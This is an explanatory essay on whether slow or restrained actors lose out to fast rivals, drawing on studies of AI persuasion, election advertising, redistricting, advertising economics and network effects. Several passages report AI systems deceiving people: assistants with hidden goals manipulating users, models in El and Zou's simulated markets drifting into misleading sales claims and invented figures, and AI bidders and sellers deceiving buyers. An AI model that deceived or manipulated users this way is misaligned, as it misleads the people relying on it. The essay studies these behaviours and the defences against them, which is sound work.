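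An AI adviser can be more selective, because it reads the conversation as it happens. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions to make, such as which fund to invest in, and an AI assistant to discuss each one with. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal, and users made the choice those assistants were pushing 65% of the time. When a second AI, the warden, watched the conversation and sent the user private advice, the figure fell to 30%. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulative assistant, which is encouraging for anyone whose rivals have better AI.

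The warden sometimes raised false alarms, and honest assistants succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when it was present. This is a measurable form of the harm isolation does. If wrongly trusting an assistant is as bad as wrongly doubting one, then when fewer than about a fifth of the assistants are manipulative, the warden's false alarms do more harm than the manipulation it prevents. A determined rival could also train its persuader to get past a known warden.

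People may not need to recognise manipulation to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that warned users during a conversation when an AI was, for example, flattering them or pushing a brand. Among 150 participants, immediate warnings cut the rate at which people followed manipulative recommendations from 72% to 54%, yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves. Making people write a response to each warning did not clearly add any benefit.

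These defences give Slow's people an alternative to cutting themselves off, but none removed the effect. The experiments were also all short, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to disclosures and stop reacting to them.

### Why persuading millions is harder

Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the 2026 study. A campaign has to find people who will give a political chatbot that much time. If it reaches one adult in a hundred and moves each of them by 13 points, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. Platforms that verify accounts can also keep persuaders out.

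Tailoring manipulation to its target has so far added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In the warden experiment, manipulators who knew their targets' personalities did not do significantly better. Strangers may also be the wrong comparison for AI, because people often listen most to friends or a doctor they know, and the AI in these experiments had no such relationship with the people it tried to persuade.

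The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's effect on donations.

The assistants people already use are a more plausible route to mass persuasion than campaign chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, and their developers can decide which positions a model will argue for. Nobody has tested whether many conversations over several years would sustain or increase the persuasive effect. Developers who tune models for engagement would get more of those conversations.

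Slowness can be an advantage because the effect of persuasion fades. If Slow's people wait ten months between hearing an argument and making an irreversible decision, a single conversation loses about 85% of its effect before they decide, while Fast's people decide the same day under its full effect. A rival can repeat its arguments during the wait, but Slow's people can use the same months to hear the other side. Christiano's suggestion of restricting binding commitments would give some of this protection to people who would otherwise decide in a hurry.

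## Elections and AI-optimised campaigning

Voters have to decide by election day, even if a careful person would otherwise wait months before acting on an argument. The competition on that day is zero-sum in form, because the US House of Representatives has 435 seats however well the candidates campaign. If both candidates in a district double their votes, the result stays the same.

The stakes of an election aren't fixed, because the winner governs everybody. Good government can leave both sides' voters better off, and a campaign that tells people something true about the candidates may help them choose well.

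A candidate who gets 49.9% of the votes in a two-way American race wins nothing, while a party with the same share under proportional representation gets about half the seats. A small handicap can therefore make an American candidate lose a close race, but it won't change the result of a safe one. The penalty depends on how close races are and how many votes a campaign can shift.

### How many votes a campaign moves

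Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine of their own on personal contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

Campaigns do better when they know whom to talk to. Working America, a canvassing group linked to trade unions, ran experiments early in one campaign to find out which voters it could still persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gave the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than it would have won by relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

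Advertisements also have small effects. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 of them in 59 randomised experiments. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, reports that an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.056 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of that size. Attack advertisements were no more effective than positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later tested a set of advertisements in a real election, where they appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the vote in the precincts that received them.

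These experiments measure the effect of a little more campaigning on voters who already hear plenty from both sides. They don't show that a candidate could stop campaigning without losing votes. As The New Republic points out, no candidate will stop advertising to find out. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging mild restraint, such as refusing one kind of advertisement, than total restraint.

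### Testing many advertisements and running the best

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested on over 500,000 survey respondents in 2018 and 2020. The researchers had every experiment from the testing company, Swayable, so the campaigns could not leave out the ones that failed. In races below the presidential level, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points.

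Some advertisements worked much better than others. In the down-ballot 2020 races, their effects typically differed from the average by about 0.5 points (one standard deviation), so advertisements 50% more persuasive than average were common. Hewitt and colleagues found it very hard to predict which would do well. They checked tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, but features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. An AI that has studied the last election's best advertisements may therefore fail to predict what will work in this one, and even a very fast campaign has to wait for people to answer its surveys.

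Suppose a campaign in one of those lower 2020 races makes ten advertisements, tests them all and runs the best. If their effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

1.2 + 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 2.0 points

The campaign gets at most about 64% more persuasion from the same airtime, and only if its tests make no errors. If the errors are as large as the real differences between advertisements, it captures only about 70% of that gain. AI makes it cheap to produce a hundred advertisements instead of ten, but the best of a hundred would have an average effect of about 2.5 points, only a quarter more than the best of ten.

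Survey respondents watch what the researchers show them and answer straight away, whereas real voters often aren't paying attention. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* estimates that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. By that estimate, an average advertisement would have an effect of 0.012 points. Suppose each viewing has that effect, the effects add up, and two rival campaigns each reach every voter 100 times. If neither campaign tests its advertisements, their effects cancel. If one tests ten advertisements and the other tests none, the one that tests gains about 0.77 points of the vote, or 2,300 votes in a district with 300,000 voters.

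The table shows what this is worth to the tester, assuming that the final share typically differs from the forecast by about 3 points.

| Tester's expected share without testing | Chance of winning without testing | Chance of winning with testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 47% | 16% | 23% |
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

In a tied race, refusing to test therefore lowers a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in Tullock's formula. In a district where one side expects 60% of the vote, refusing makes almost no difference to either candidate's chances.

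Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that testing makes money matter more. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should often spend over 10% of their media budgets on testing, but a small campaign may not be able to afford it. Suppose a round of testing costs $100,000 and makes the remaining money 64% more effective. A campaign with $10 million gets the equivalent of about $16 million in untested advertising. A campaign with $150,000 gets the equivalent of only $82,000, because it has just $50,000 left for airtime, so it would do better not to test. AI could narrow this gap if it made testing much cheaper, though the rich campaign could then test more too.

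### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first American elections with heavy spending on AI-generated advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups. It was still small compared with all campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reports in *2026 Elections* (2026) that $463 million was spent on Senate races in two weeks of the autumn.

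By 11 October, an earlier count by the group had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some only replaced stock footage, such as a handshake, while others showed an opponent saying things they had never said. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

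More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that they used AI, and the true proportion is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for telltale images, so they can easily miss an unlabelled video that uses AI subtly. Franz and Ridout's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) attributes the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), at least 29 of the 50 states had banned or restricted AI in campaign advertisements.

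Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and hoped voters would punish Republicans for using them, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their voters viewed it more favourably.

The party that was more restrained in its use of AI won. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses, and that their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race.

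This is limited evidence because nobody assigned AI advertisements to districts at random. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without them, or by less if there was a backlash. Effects of a point or less are hard to detect in an election where many other things favoured one party. If a fabricated video were 50% more persuasive than an average advertisement, a candidate who refused to run one would lose about 0.6 points at 100 viewings per voter. The results are stronger evidence against a much larger advantage than against one of that size.

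Talarico's case also shows that restraint has degrees. In March, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading out posts that he really had written on X (PolitiFact, 2026). A party that refused to invent quotations but allowed this kind of video would keep much of its material. Other people's choices may also help or harm a scrupulous candidate. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the Texas race during most of September, so a candidate's promise not to use deepfakes covers only a small part of the advertising.

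In an earlier example, the Indonesian party Golkar used AI before the 2024 elections to make a video of Suharto endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). Suharto, who had ruled the country as a dictator for three decades, died in 2008. His former son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency by more than 30 points, so a video that moved opinion by a few points could not have decided the result. In Europe, the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections, according to VICE (2024). AI has improved a great deal since then, so both cases are weak guides to the next election.

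### What protects slow voters

A fixed election date stops fast voters from gaining an advantage over slow ones, because a person who takes a year to choose a candidate and a person who chooses in a second each cast one vote. The date also gives a slow campaign time to answer most attacks. If a rival publishes a false video months before the vote, a campaign that needs a fortnight to agree on its reply still has time to spread that reply.

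That protection runs out in the last few days. Persuasion fades, so campaigns have reason to save their strongest material for the end, when a slow opponent cannot answer in time. Some countries try to prevent this by banning campaigning just before the vote, but a ban can also stop the victim of a late attack from responding. In May 2017, hackers published a large collection of documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign on the Friday evening before the French run-off, hours before the legal ban on campaigning began. Macron's staff issued a statement just before midnight, and he won with 66% of the vote.

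A campaign can reduce this risk by having AI draft its replies within minutes. It still needs somebody who can quickly confirm that a video is false, which the candidate can do more easily than a voter because she knows what she said.

Spending limits also reduce the penalty. Under the assumptions in the testing example, a limit that cut each campaign from 100 viewings per voter to 20 would shrink the tester's gain from 0.77 points to about 0.15, and its chance of winning an otherwise tied race from 60% to 52%. Britain limits what candidates and parties may spend, but the US Supreme Court struck down limits on candidates' spending in 1976. Spending limits protect a restrained party less if its rivals can persuade people cheaply, for instance with chatbots that need no airtime. They also stop a rich but restrained party from outspending its rivals to make up for the handicap.

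Even without limits, much of the two sides' advertising cancels out. In the two weeks to 11 October 2026, advertisers spent $267 million for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones. If this meant 115 viewings per voter for one side and 85 for the other, the gap of about $70 million would be worth less than 0.4 points. If the side with 85 suddenly stopped advertising, all 115 of its rival's viewings would go unanswered, and it would lose about 1.4 points.

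Finally, the loser can run again. House members serve two-year terms and senators six-year terms, so one bad campaign does not shut the loser out permanently unless the winners use their power to change the rules of the next election.

### Redrawing the map

American politicians can do that by redrawing electoral districts. States normally do so once a decade, after the census. In most of them the legislature draws the lines, and a party that controls it can win more seats without winning any more votes.

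Suppose a state has ten equal districts and its voters split evenly between Party A and Party B. A redraws the map so that B has 78% of the voters in three districts and A has 62% in each of the other seven. A now wins seven seats with half the votes. Suppose B controls a second state just like it. If neither party redraws its map and each state's seats split evenly, each party wins ten seats. If only A redraws, it wins twelve seats and B wins eight. If both redraw, each wins ten again.

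A party that refuses to redraw therefore falls from 50% of the seats to 40%, whatever its candidates do afterwards. This loss is much larger than any penalty in the advertising examples and lasts as long as the map does.

In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map in the middle of the decade, at President Trump's urging, hoping to win up to five more seats. Republicans had won the House by 220 seats to 215 in 2024, so a switch of three would have changed control. California's Democrats could not do the same, because in 2010 voters had given the job of drawing congressional maps to an independent commission. They asked voters to set the commission's map aside until after the 2030 census and use one designed to win Democrats up to five more seats. About 64% of voters agreed in November 2025. Missouri and North Carolina also drew new maps that autumn, each meant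 to win Republicans one more seat, and the redrawing continued into 2026.

Californians kept their restraint in the regular redistricting of 2021, although politicians elsewhere were drawing maps for their own advantage. They gave it up when a rival escalated and the probable loss became easy to count. Many who voted for the change may still have preferred commissions to draw the maps everywhere.

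California, by contrast, lost little by moving slowly. A referendum is a slow way to approve a map, but voters approved this one 67 days after the Texas governor signed his, and the midterms, the deadline for both sides, were still a year away. Faster AI would not have helped much, because computers can produce thousands of possible maps in a day and the legal steps took most of the time.

Some politicians held back anyway. In December 2025, Indiana's Republican-led Senate voted 31 to 19 against a congressional map aimed at the state's two Democratic seats, despite pressure from Trump. The senators kept their own seats in the meantime, and their restraint mainly hurt their party in Washington.

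Aggressive maps are also risky. To win nine seats out of ten, A has to draw one district where 90% of voters support B and spread its own supporters so thinly that they make up only about 54% of each of the others. If the state then swung five points to B, A would lose all nine seats. A party that draws a less aggressive map may lose no seats in a bad year.

### Costs that fall on voters

AI-optimised campaigning can do voters great harm even when it puts restrained candidates at only a slight disadvantage. If two candidates each publish a convincing fake video of the other, the effects on vote share may cancel out, but the public is left believing two false things. An experiment that measured only vote shares would then find no effect.

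People who recognise the fakes may also be harmed. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore," and so believe nothing. They would then give less weight to true reports, which helps politicians who want to dismiss real recordings as fake. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Axios, 2026), Nate Persily of Stanford said that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Candidates also have to spend time denying things they never said instead of explaining what they would do. The size of these harms is unclear, since surveys show that people are worried but not how much worse their decisions become.

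Voters also lose when the parties' gains from redrawing cancel out. In the two-state example, each party ends up with the ten seats it started with, but no district in either state is now closer than 62 to 38, so voters who change their minds in November can hardly change who represents them. Congress could bind both parties at once by banning redrawing between censuses, though the party that expects to gain more from the next map has a reason to vote against the ban.

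## Attention and advertising

Sellers compete for people's attention every day, while political campaigns peak every few years. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon explained that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) discusses the essay. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes Simon's further point that people then need to allocate their attention efficiently among too many sources.

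The supply of attention is nearly fixed. People can move time from sleep or gardening to their phones, but only within a 24-hour day. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, estimated that even an intense online campaign gets only about 2% of the advertising attention of the people it targets. AI makes it cheap for every advertiser to double its output, but if they all did and people watched no more than before, such a campaign would still get about 2%.

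### Enlarging a market or dividing it

Informative advertising tells people something they didn't know, such as that a product exists or what it costs. It can be positive-sum because it can bring in new customers, such as patients who learn that their disease now has a treatment. Combative advertising only moves customers between rivals, so it is negative-sum once the cost of the advertising is counted. Most advertisements do some of both.

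Suppose two cigarette makers compete for smokers who bring in $100 million of profit a year, and Tullock's formula applies with r = 1. Each spends $25 million on advertising, wins half the smokers and keeps $25 million. If neither advertised, each would keep $50 million. But if only one stopped, the other could take all the smokers with a token campaign. Both companies would therefore welcome a ban on advertising, though neither would stop on its own.

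Congress banned cigarette commercials from US television and radio from 2 January 1971. *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior in the cigarette industry* (Gallet, 1999) found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand, which suggests that it mostly shifted sales between companies. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* uses data from 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest mix of production and marketing for each year's sales. It found that the industry spent far too much on broadcast advertising before the ban, and that the best amount for the industry as a whole was zero. Its measure of waste from a poor mix of spending fell by about 89% after the ban.

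Whether the firms got richer is less clear. Earlier work found a rise in profits, but two later studies of share prices found no gain for tobacco investors. Firms also soon found other ways to compete and moved money into print. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, notes that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply and then passed its old level within five years. The published version of the paper attributes 26% of that rebound to learning and 74% to the industry's own dynamics. A ban on one method of competing can therefore save money for only a few years if rivals can switch to another.

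The ban's effect is also hard to isolate because anti-smoking messages left the air together with the commercials. A 1979 Cato Institute article notes that cigarette consumption rose afterwards, and calls the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Established brands may have gained at the expense of newcomers, since *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brands significantly more after the ban.

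### What a brand loses by not advertising

Being the only firm to stop advertising is probably not disastrous for most established brands, although it looks that way in the two-firm example. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Firms usually advertise most where they expect to sell most, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, they used chance variation in how many advertisements ran. Firms buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance, so the number of advertisements in a given city and week depends partly on which slots were left. They compared sales in the same stores when more or fewer advertisements had run, adjusted for season and prices, and allowed each advertisement to affect sales for up to a year.

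For the median brand, doubling advertising raised sales by about 1%, while a 1% price cut raised them by about 1.6%. For two thirds of the brands, the effect of advertising was indistinguishable from zero.

One study compared each brand's actual television advertising with none at all, assuming that the manufacturer keeps 30% of the retail price as profit. The median brand got back 43 cents of profit for every dollar it spent, and only 34% of brands came out ahead. Advertising clearly lost money for 30% of brands and clearly made money for 12%, but the data could not settle the rest. The calculation holds rivals' advertising constant, so it estimates what a firm would gain or lose by stopping alone. For about two thirds of these brands, the best estimate is that stopping would have increased profit.

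Rivals' advertisements also did little harm on average. For about four fifths of brands with a measured competitor, the competitor's advertising had no detectable effect. For the rest, it was as likely to help as to hurt, perhaps because it drew new customers to the whole category.

All these brands were already well known. A new, unknown product may need advertising to sell at all, and a famous brand that stopped advertising on television for ten years might fade in a way that a one-year window would miss.

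Firms keep spending on advertising partly because they can't easily find out whether it works. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online experiments with American retailers and brokerages. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide.

An earlier version of the paper works through a typical case. A campaign costs 14 cents a person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as profit, so the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents a person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 a person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If a million people see the campaign and another million don't, the margin of error on the difference in sales is about 21 cents a person, or about 74 percentage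 points of return. A firm whose true return was 25% could typically conclude only that its return was between about −50% and +100%.

Lewis and Rao infer that there is little "selective pressure" on advertising budgets. Firms that waste money on advertising don't learn that they are wasting it, and competition doesn't quickly remove them. A firm that stays out of advertising on principle can survive for the same reason. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They also expected the very largest firms to gain an advantage as experiments became common, because only those firms can run tests big enough to learn from. Shapiro and colleagues add that managers may fear for their careers if a test shows that their campaigns lost money.

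### How AI makes and tests advertisements

An automated advertising system works in a loop. A generative model writes many versions of an advertisement. A second model, trained on the results of past campaigns, predicts which will do best and discards the others. The platform's own software then shows the remaining versions to people who seem likely to respond. As results come in, the system shows the better versions more often and drops the worse ones. The first model imitates the most successful versions in the next round.

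*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports field experiments with most of these steps. In two of them, the AI-refined versions clustered near the top of the ranking, above the average of the human-made or existing advertisements, but live tests were still needed to choose which to use. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) gives an idea of the scale, reporting a test of 2,000 advertisements in 400 campaigns, each comparing five advertisements in a separate area.

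Both papers measured responses such as clicks, and the first did not report effects on purchases. An advertiser can distinguish a 1.2% click rate from a 1.0% one by showing each advertisement to roughly 43,000 people, whereas the retailer above would need millions of people to learn much about sales. AI can therefore optimise quickly for what people click on, which may not be what they buy.

A slow firm loses little in advertising, because its people can set a budget and rules for what the advertisements may claim, then let an automated system run within those limits. A firm that refuses to use AI gives up more. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred AI-written advertisements based on general principles of persuasion to human-written ones by 59.1% to 40.9%, and the preference remained when they correctly identified the AI's work. AI-written advertisements matched to the reader's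 personality did only as well as those by human experts.

That preference makes the AI's advertisements about 44% more effective under Tullock's formula with r = 1. But advertising accounts for only a small part of sales, so if better advertisements work like more advertisements, this improvement would raise sales of the median brand in Shapiro and colleagues' data by about half a percent.

### Moloch's Bargain

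A system that learns from its audience may learn to deceive it, which is a concern for honest sellers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in simulated markets. Its title alludes to a 2014 essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for each task told the models to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o mini, then chose between two versions.

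The researchers trained the models on this feedback in two ways. The simpler method trained a model on the versions most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what audience members thought of each version. Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading sales claims and for figures that were not in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback.

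| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
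| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models also used populist phrases in more of their campaign speeches, up from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common but stayed below 2%.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. "Sales" means how often simulated customers chose a pitch. The 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

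El and Zou checked one result with 38 people, who compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. But they saw only the descriptions and never received a product that differed from its description.

El and Zou did not train any model to win while penalising it for deception, so their experiment doesn't show that an honest competitor would lose. Their results suggest that such a competitor would do well in sales. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches as deceptive. Even if the flagged pitches won every time, the others must have won about 54.8% of their contests. A seller who replaced the flagged pitches with ones like the rest would keep at least four fifths of the gain. The check may miss milder exaggeration, such as "high-quality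 materials", though it agreed with human readers on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

Other results support the same argument. With a second simulated audience, described only by traits such as age and income, the trained Qwen won 57.8% of its sales contests, while its share of misleading pitches hardly changed, at 1.2%. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer added figures. The argument is weaker for elections, because at least a quarter of the trained models' speeches used populist phrases, which could account for the whole gain.

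The experiment shows that a seller can become less honest without deciding to. The models had instructions to stick to the facts but drifted from them in most cases. A scrupulous firm that copies its rivals' methods therefore has to check what the system writes. El and Zou suggest running such checks during training. They also think real customers might reduce the problem, because they can look things up and punish false claims.

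### When honest sellers can win

Permission to lie also didn't help AI bidders win in *Evolving Deception* (2026). With explicit permission, GPT-5 deceived more densely but its win rate didn't improve, and one group of models won 66% of multi-round contests with permission and 80% without it. But most bidders deceived even without permission, so the comparison was between more and less deception. The paper reaches a different conclusion about agents that learn from repeated contests, which its subtitle summarises as *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*.

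Honest sellers do better when lying costs a seller money later. Suppose a false claim wins a seller 56 customers out of 100 instead of 50, at a profit of $30 each. The lie adds $180 in profit. If each warranty refund costs the seller $60, the lie loses money once more than three customers claim one. An honest seller can offer the same warranty and pay out much less often.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested this in a simulated online market with AI sellers. When sellers had only a reputation to lose, levels of deception were broadly similar under each kind of financial pressure. Adding warranties brought deception close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or debt, and both sellers' profits and buyers' satisfaction were higher. But once a price war had made margins thin enough, sellers with warranties deceived buyers about as often as sellers with only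 a reputation to lose.

The owner of a marketplace can strengthen the reward for honesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that most research on dishonest AI sellers either diagnoses the behaviour or alters the model, and proposes reputation penalties set by the platform instead. Governments can do the same for a whole economy. American law already prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and each conviction slightly reduces the incentive for others to lie.

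Buyers may also delegate their shopping to AI assistants. An assistant can read a thousand product descriptions and compare them with reviews, which removes much of the scarcity of attention that Simon described. El and Zou point out that sellers would then train their systems to appeal to the buyers' AI instead of the buyers. El and Zou's simulated customers would closely match such a market. A seller who finds a weakness in one popular assistant could exploit everyone who uses it.

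Slower media are in a worse position than honest sellers, because few readers ask for a refund when a story is false. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. A newsroom that waits to confirm the number publishes after posts that did not, and by then some readers have lost interest. AI can speed up much of the checking, but it can't make sources such as hospitals respond sooner. Shapiro and colleagues warn of a separate risk to television, whose business model might not survive if advertisers came to accept how little their commercials achieve.

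### Users who would leave together

Platforms sell their users' attention, and many users would prefer not to supply it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first measured how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a deactivation covering all participating students on the campus, which would go ahead if two thirds of students signed up. Real payments depended on the answers.

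*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average while others stayed, and at $39 when fewer people on campus used it. On average, they would have paid $24 for a shutdown that included everyone. The average user would therefore lose by leaving alone, even though they would prefer that everyone left. In the 2023 version, whose dollar figures differ slightly, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

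To test whether students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and users put a large positive value on the product's existence. Many students doubted that the campus shutdown would happen, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely gave more negative values. The participants were all college students, and older users may feel less pressure to be where their friends are.

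The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out. Luxury brands, which are largely positional goods, may work similarly. In a separate survey with no money at stake, 44% of people who had bought such brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without them.

A company can profit from this without improving its product. Platforms only need to make leaving worse than staying, as Donaldson (2026) argues in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from other phones in green bubbles that some teenagers find embarrassing. They favour regulating features that mainly penalise non-users, and also discuss taxes and voluntary coordination schemes. The two-thirds rule in their experiment is one such scheme, because a student who signs up never has to leave alone.

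## First movers and winner-take-all technology markets

Many students in the TikTok experiment stayed on the app because other students were there. A company that signs up such users early can be hard to dislodge. But economists distinguish winner-take-all markets from first-mover advantage, so a slow firm may still have a chance in technology markets.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, traced it to a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets such as good locations, and customers' reluctance to switch. They also noted that a later firm can copy what the pioneer paid to develop and can wait until customers' preferences are clear. It may also arrive with a newer technology that the pioneer is too inflexible to adopt.

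In a winner-take-all market, a small lead in quality or popularity brings most of the rewards. Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why this happens to performers. One recording can serve millions of listeners, so the best singer can sell to nearly all of them, and a singer who is almost as good earns far less. In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook found the same pattern in many other trades. In Tullock's formula, such a market has a high r.

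A firm can dominate a market without being first, as Google did after AltaVista and Facebook did after Myspace. A slow firm that deliberates before entering loses if the market rewards being first, but it can still win if the market rewards the best product and its own is better when it enters.

### How a market tips

A product has increasing returns if it becomes better or cheaper as more people use it. Network effects are one cause. For example, a messaging app is more useful when more of one's friends have it. Large fixed costs are another, because a firm can spread a cost such as writing a program over all its customers. Switching costs, the money and trouble of changing supplier, then help the firm keep its customers.

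*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how one product can win such a market by chance. In a simplified version of Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose permanently between products A and B. Half prefer A by $10.50, and half prefer B by $10.50. Each existing user of a product makes it worth $1 more to the next customer.

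At first customers buy whichever product they prefer, so which one pulls ahead depends on luck. Once A leads by 11 users, its extra users are worth $11 to each new customer, which is more than B's fans would gain from buying the product they prefer. They buy A too, which widens its lead, so B never sells again. The same happens to A if B gets 11 ahead first. On average, one of them reaches that lead after 121 customers.

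| Starting position | A's chance of taking the market |
|---|---|
| Equal products, equal start | 50% |
| Equal products, A has 5 users already | 73% |
| A is worth $3 more to everyone, equal start | 64% |
| A is worth $3 more to everyone, B has 5 users already | 41% |

A careful firm that takes extra time to make a better product is like A in the bottom row. It loses more often than it wins because its rival has already served five people. If the rival had served 14, A would never make a sale.

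Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, stresses that luck does not average out in this market. The first ten of a thousand coin tosses hardly matter, but early chance events here may decide the outcome. Customers' expectations can speed up the process, since those who prefer B may give up on it as soon as they think A will win.

The result depends on returns that keep increasing. If extra users stopped adding value after the tenth, a lead could never be worth more than $10, nobody would give up a favourite, and the two products would share the market about equally. Arthur also assumes that customers choose only once. If they chose again every month, and a new product's advantages were worth more than the old one's extra users, a late firm could still win them over.

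### What happened to the pioneers

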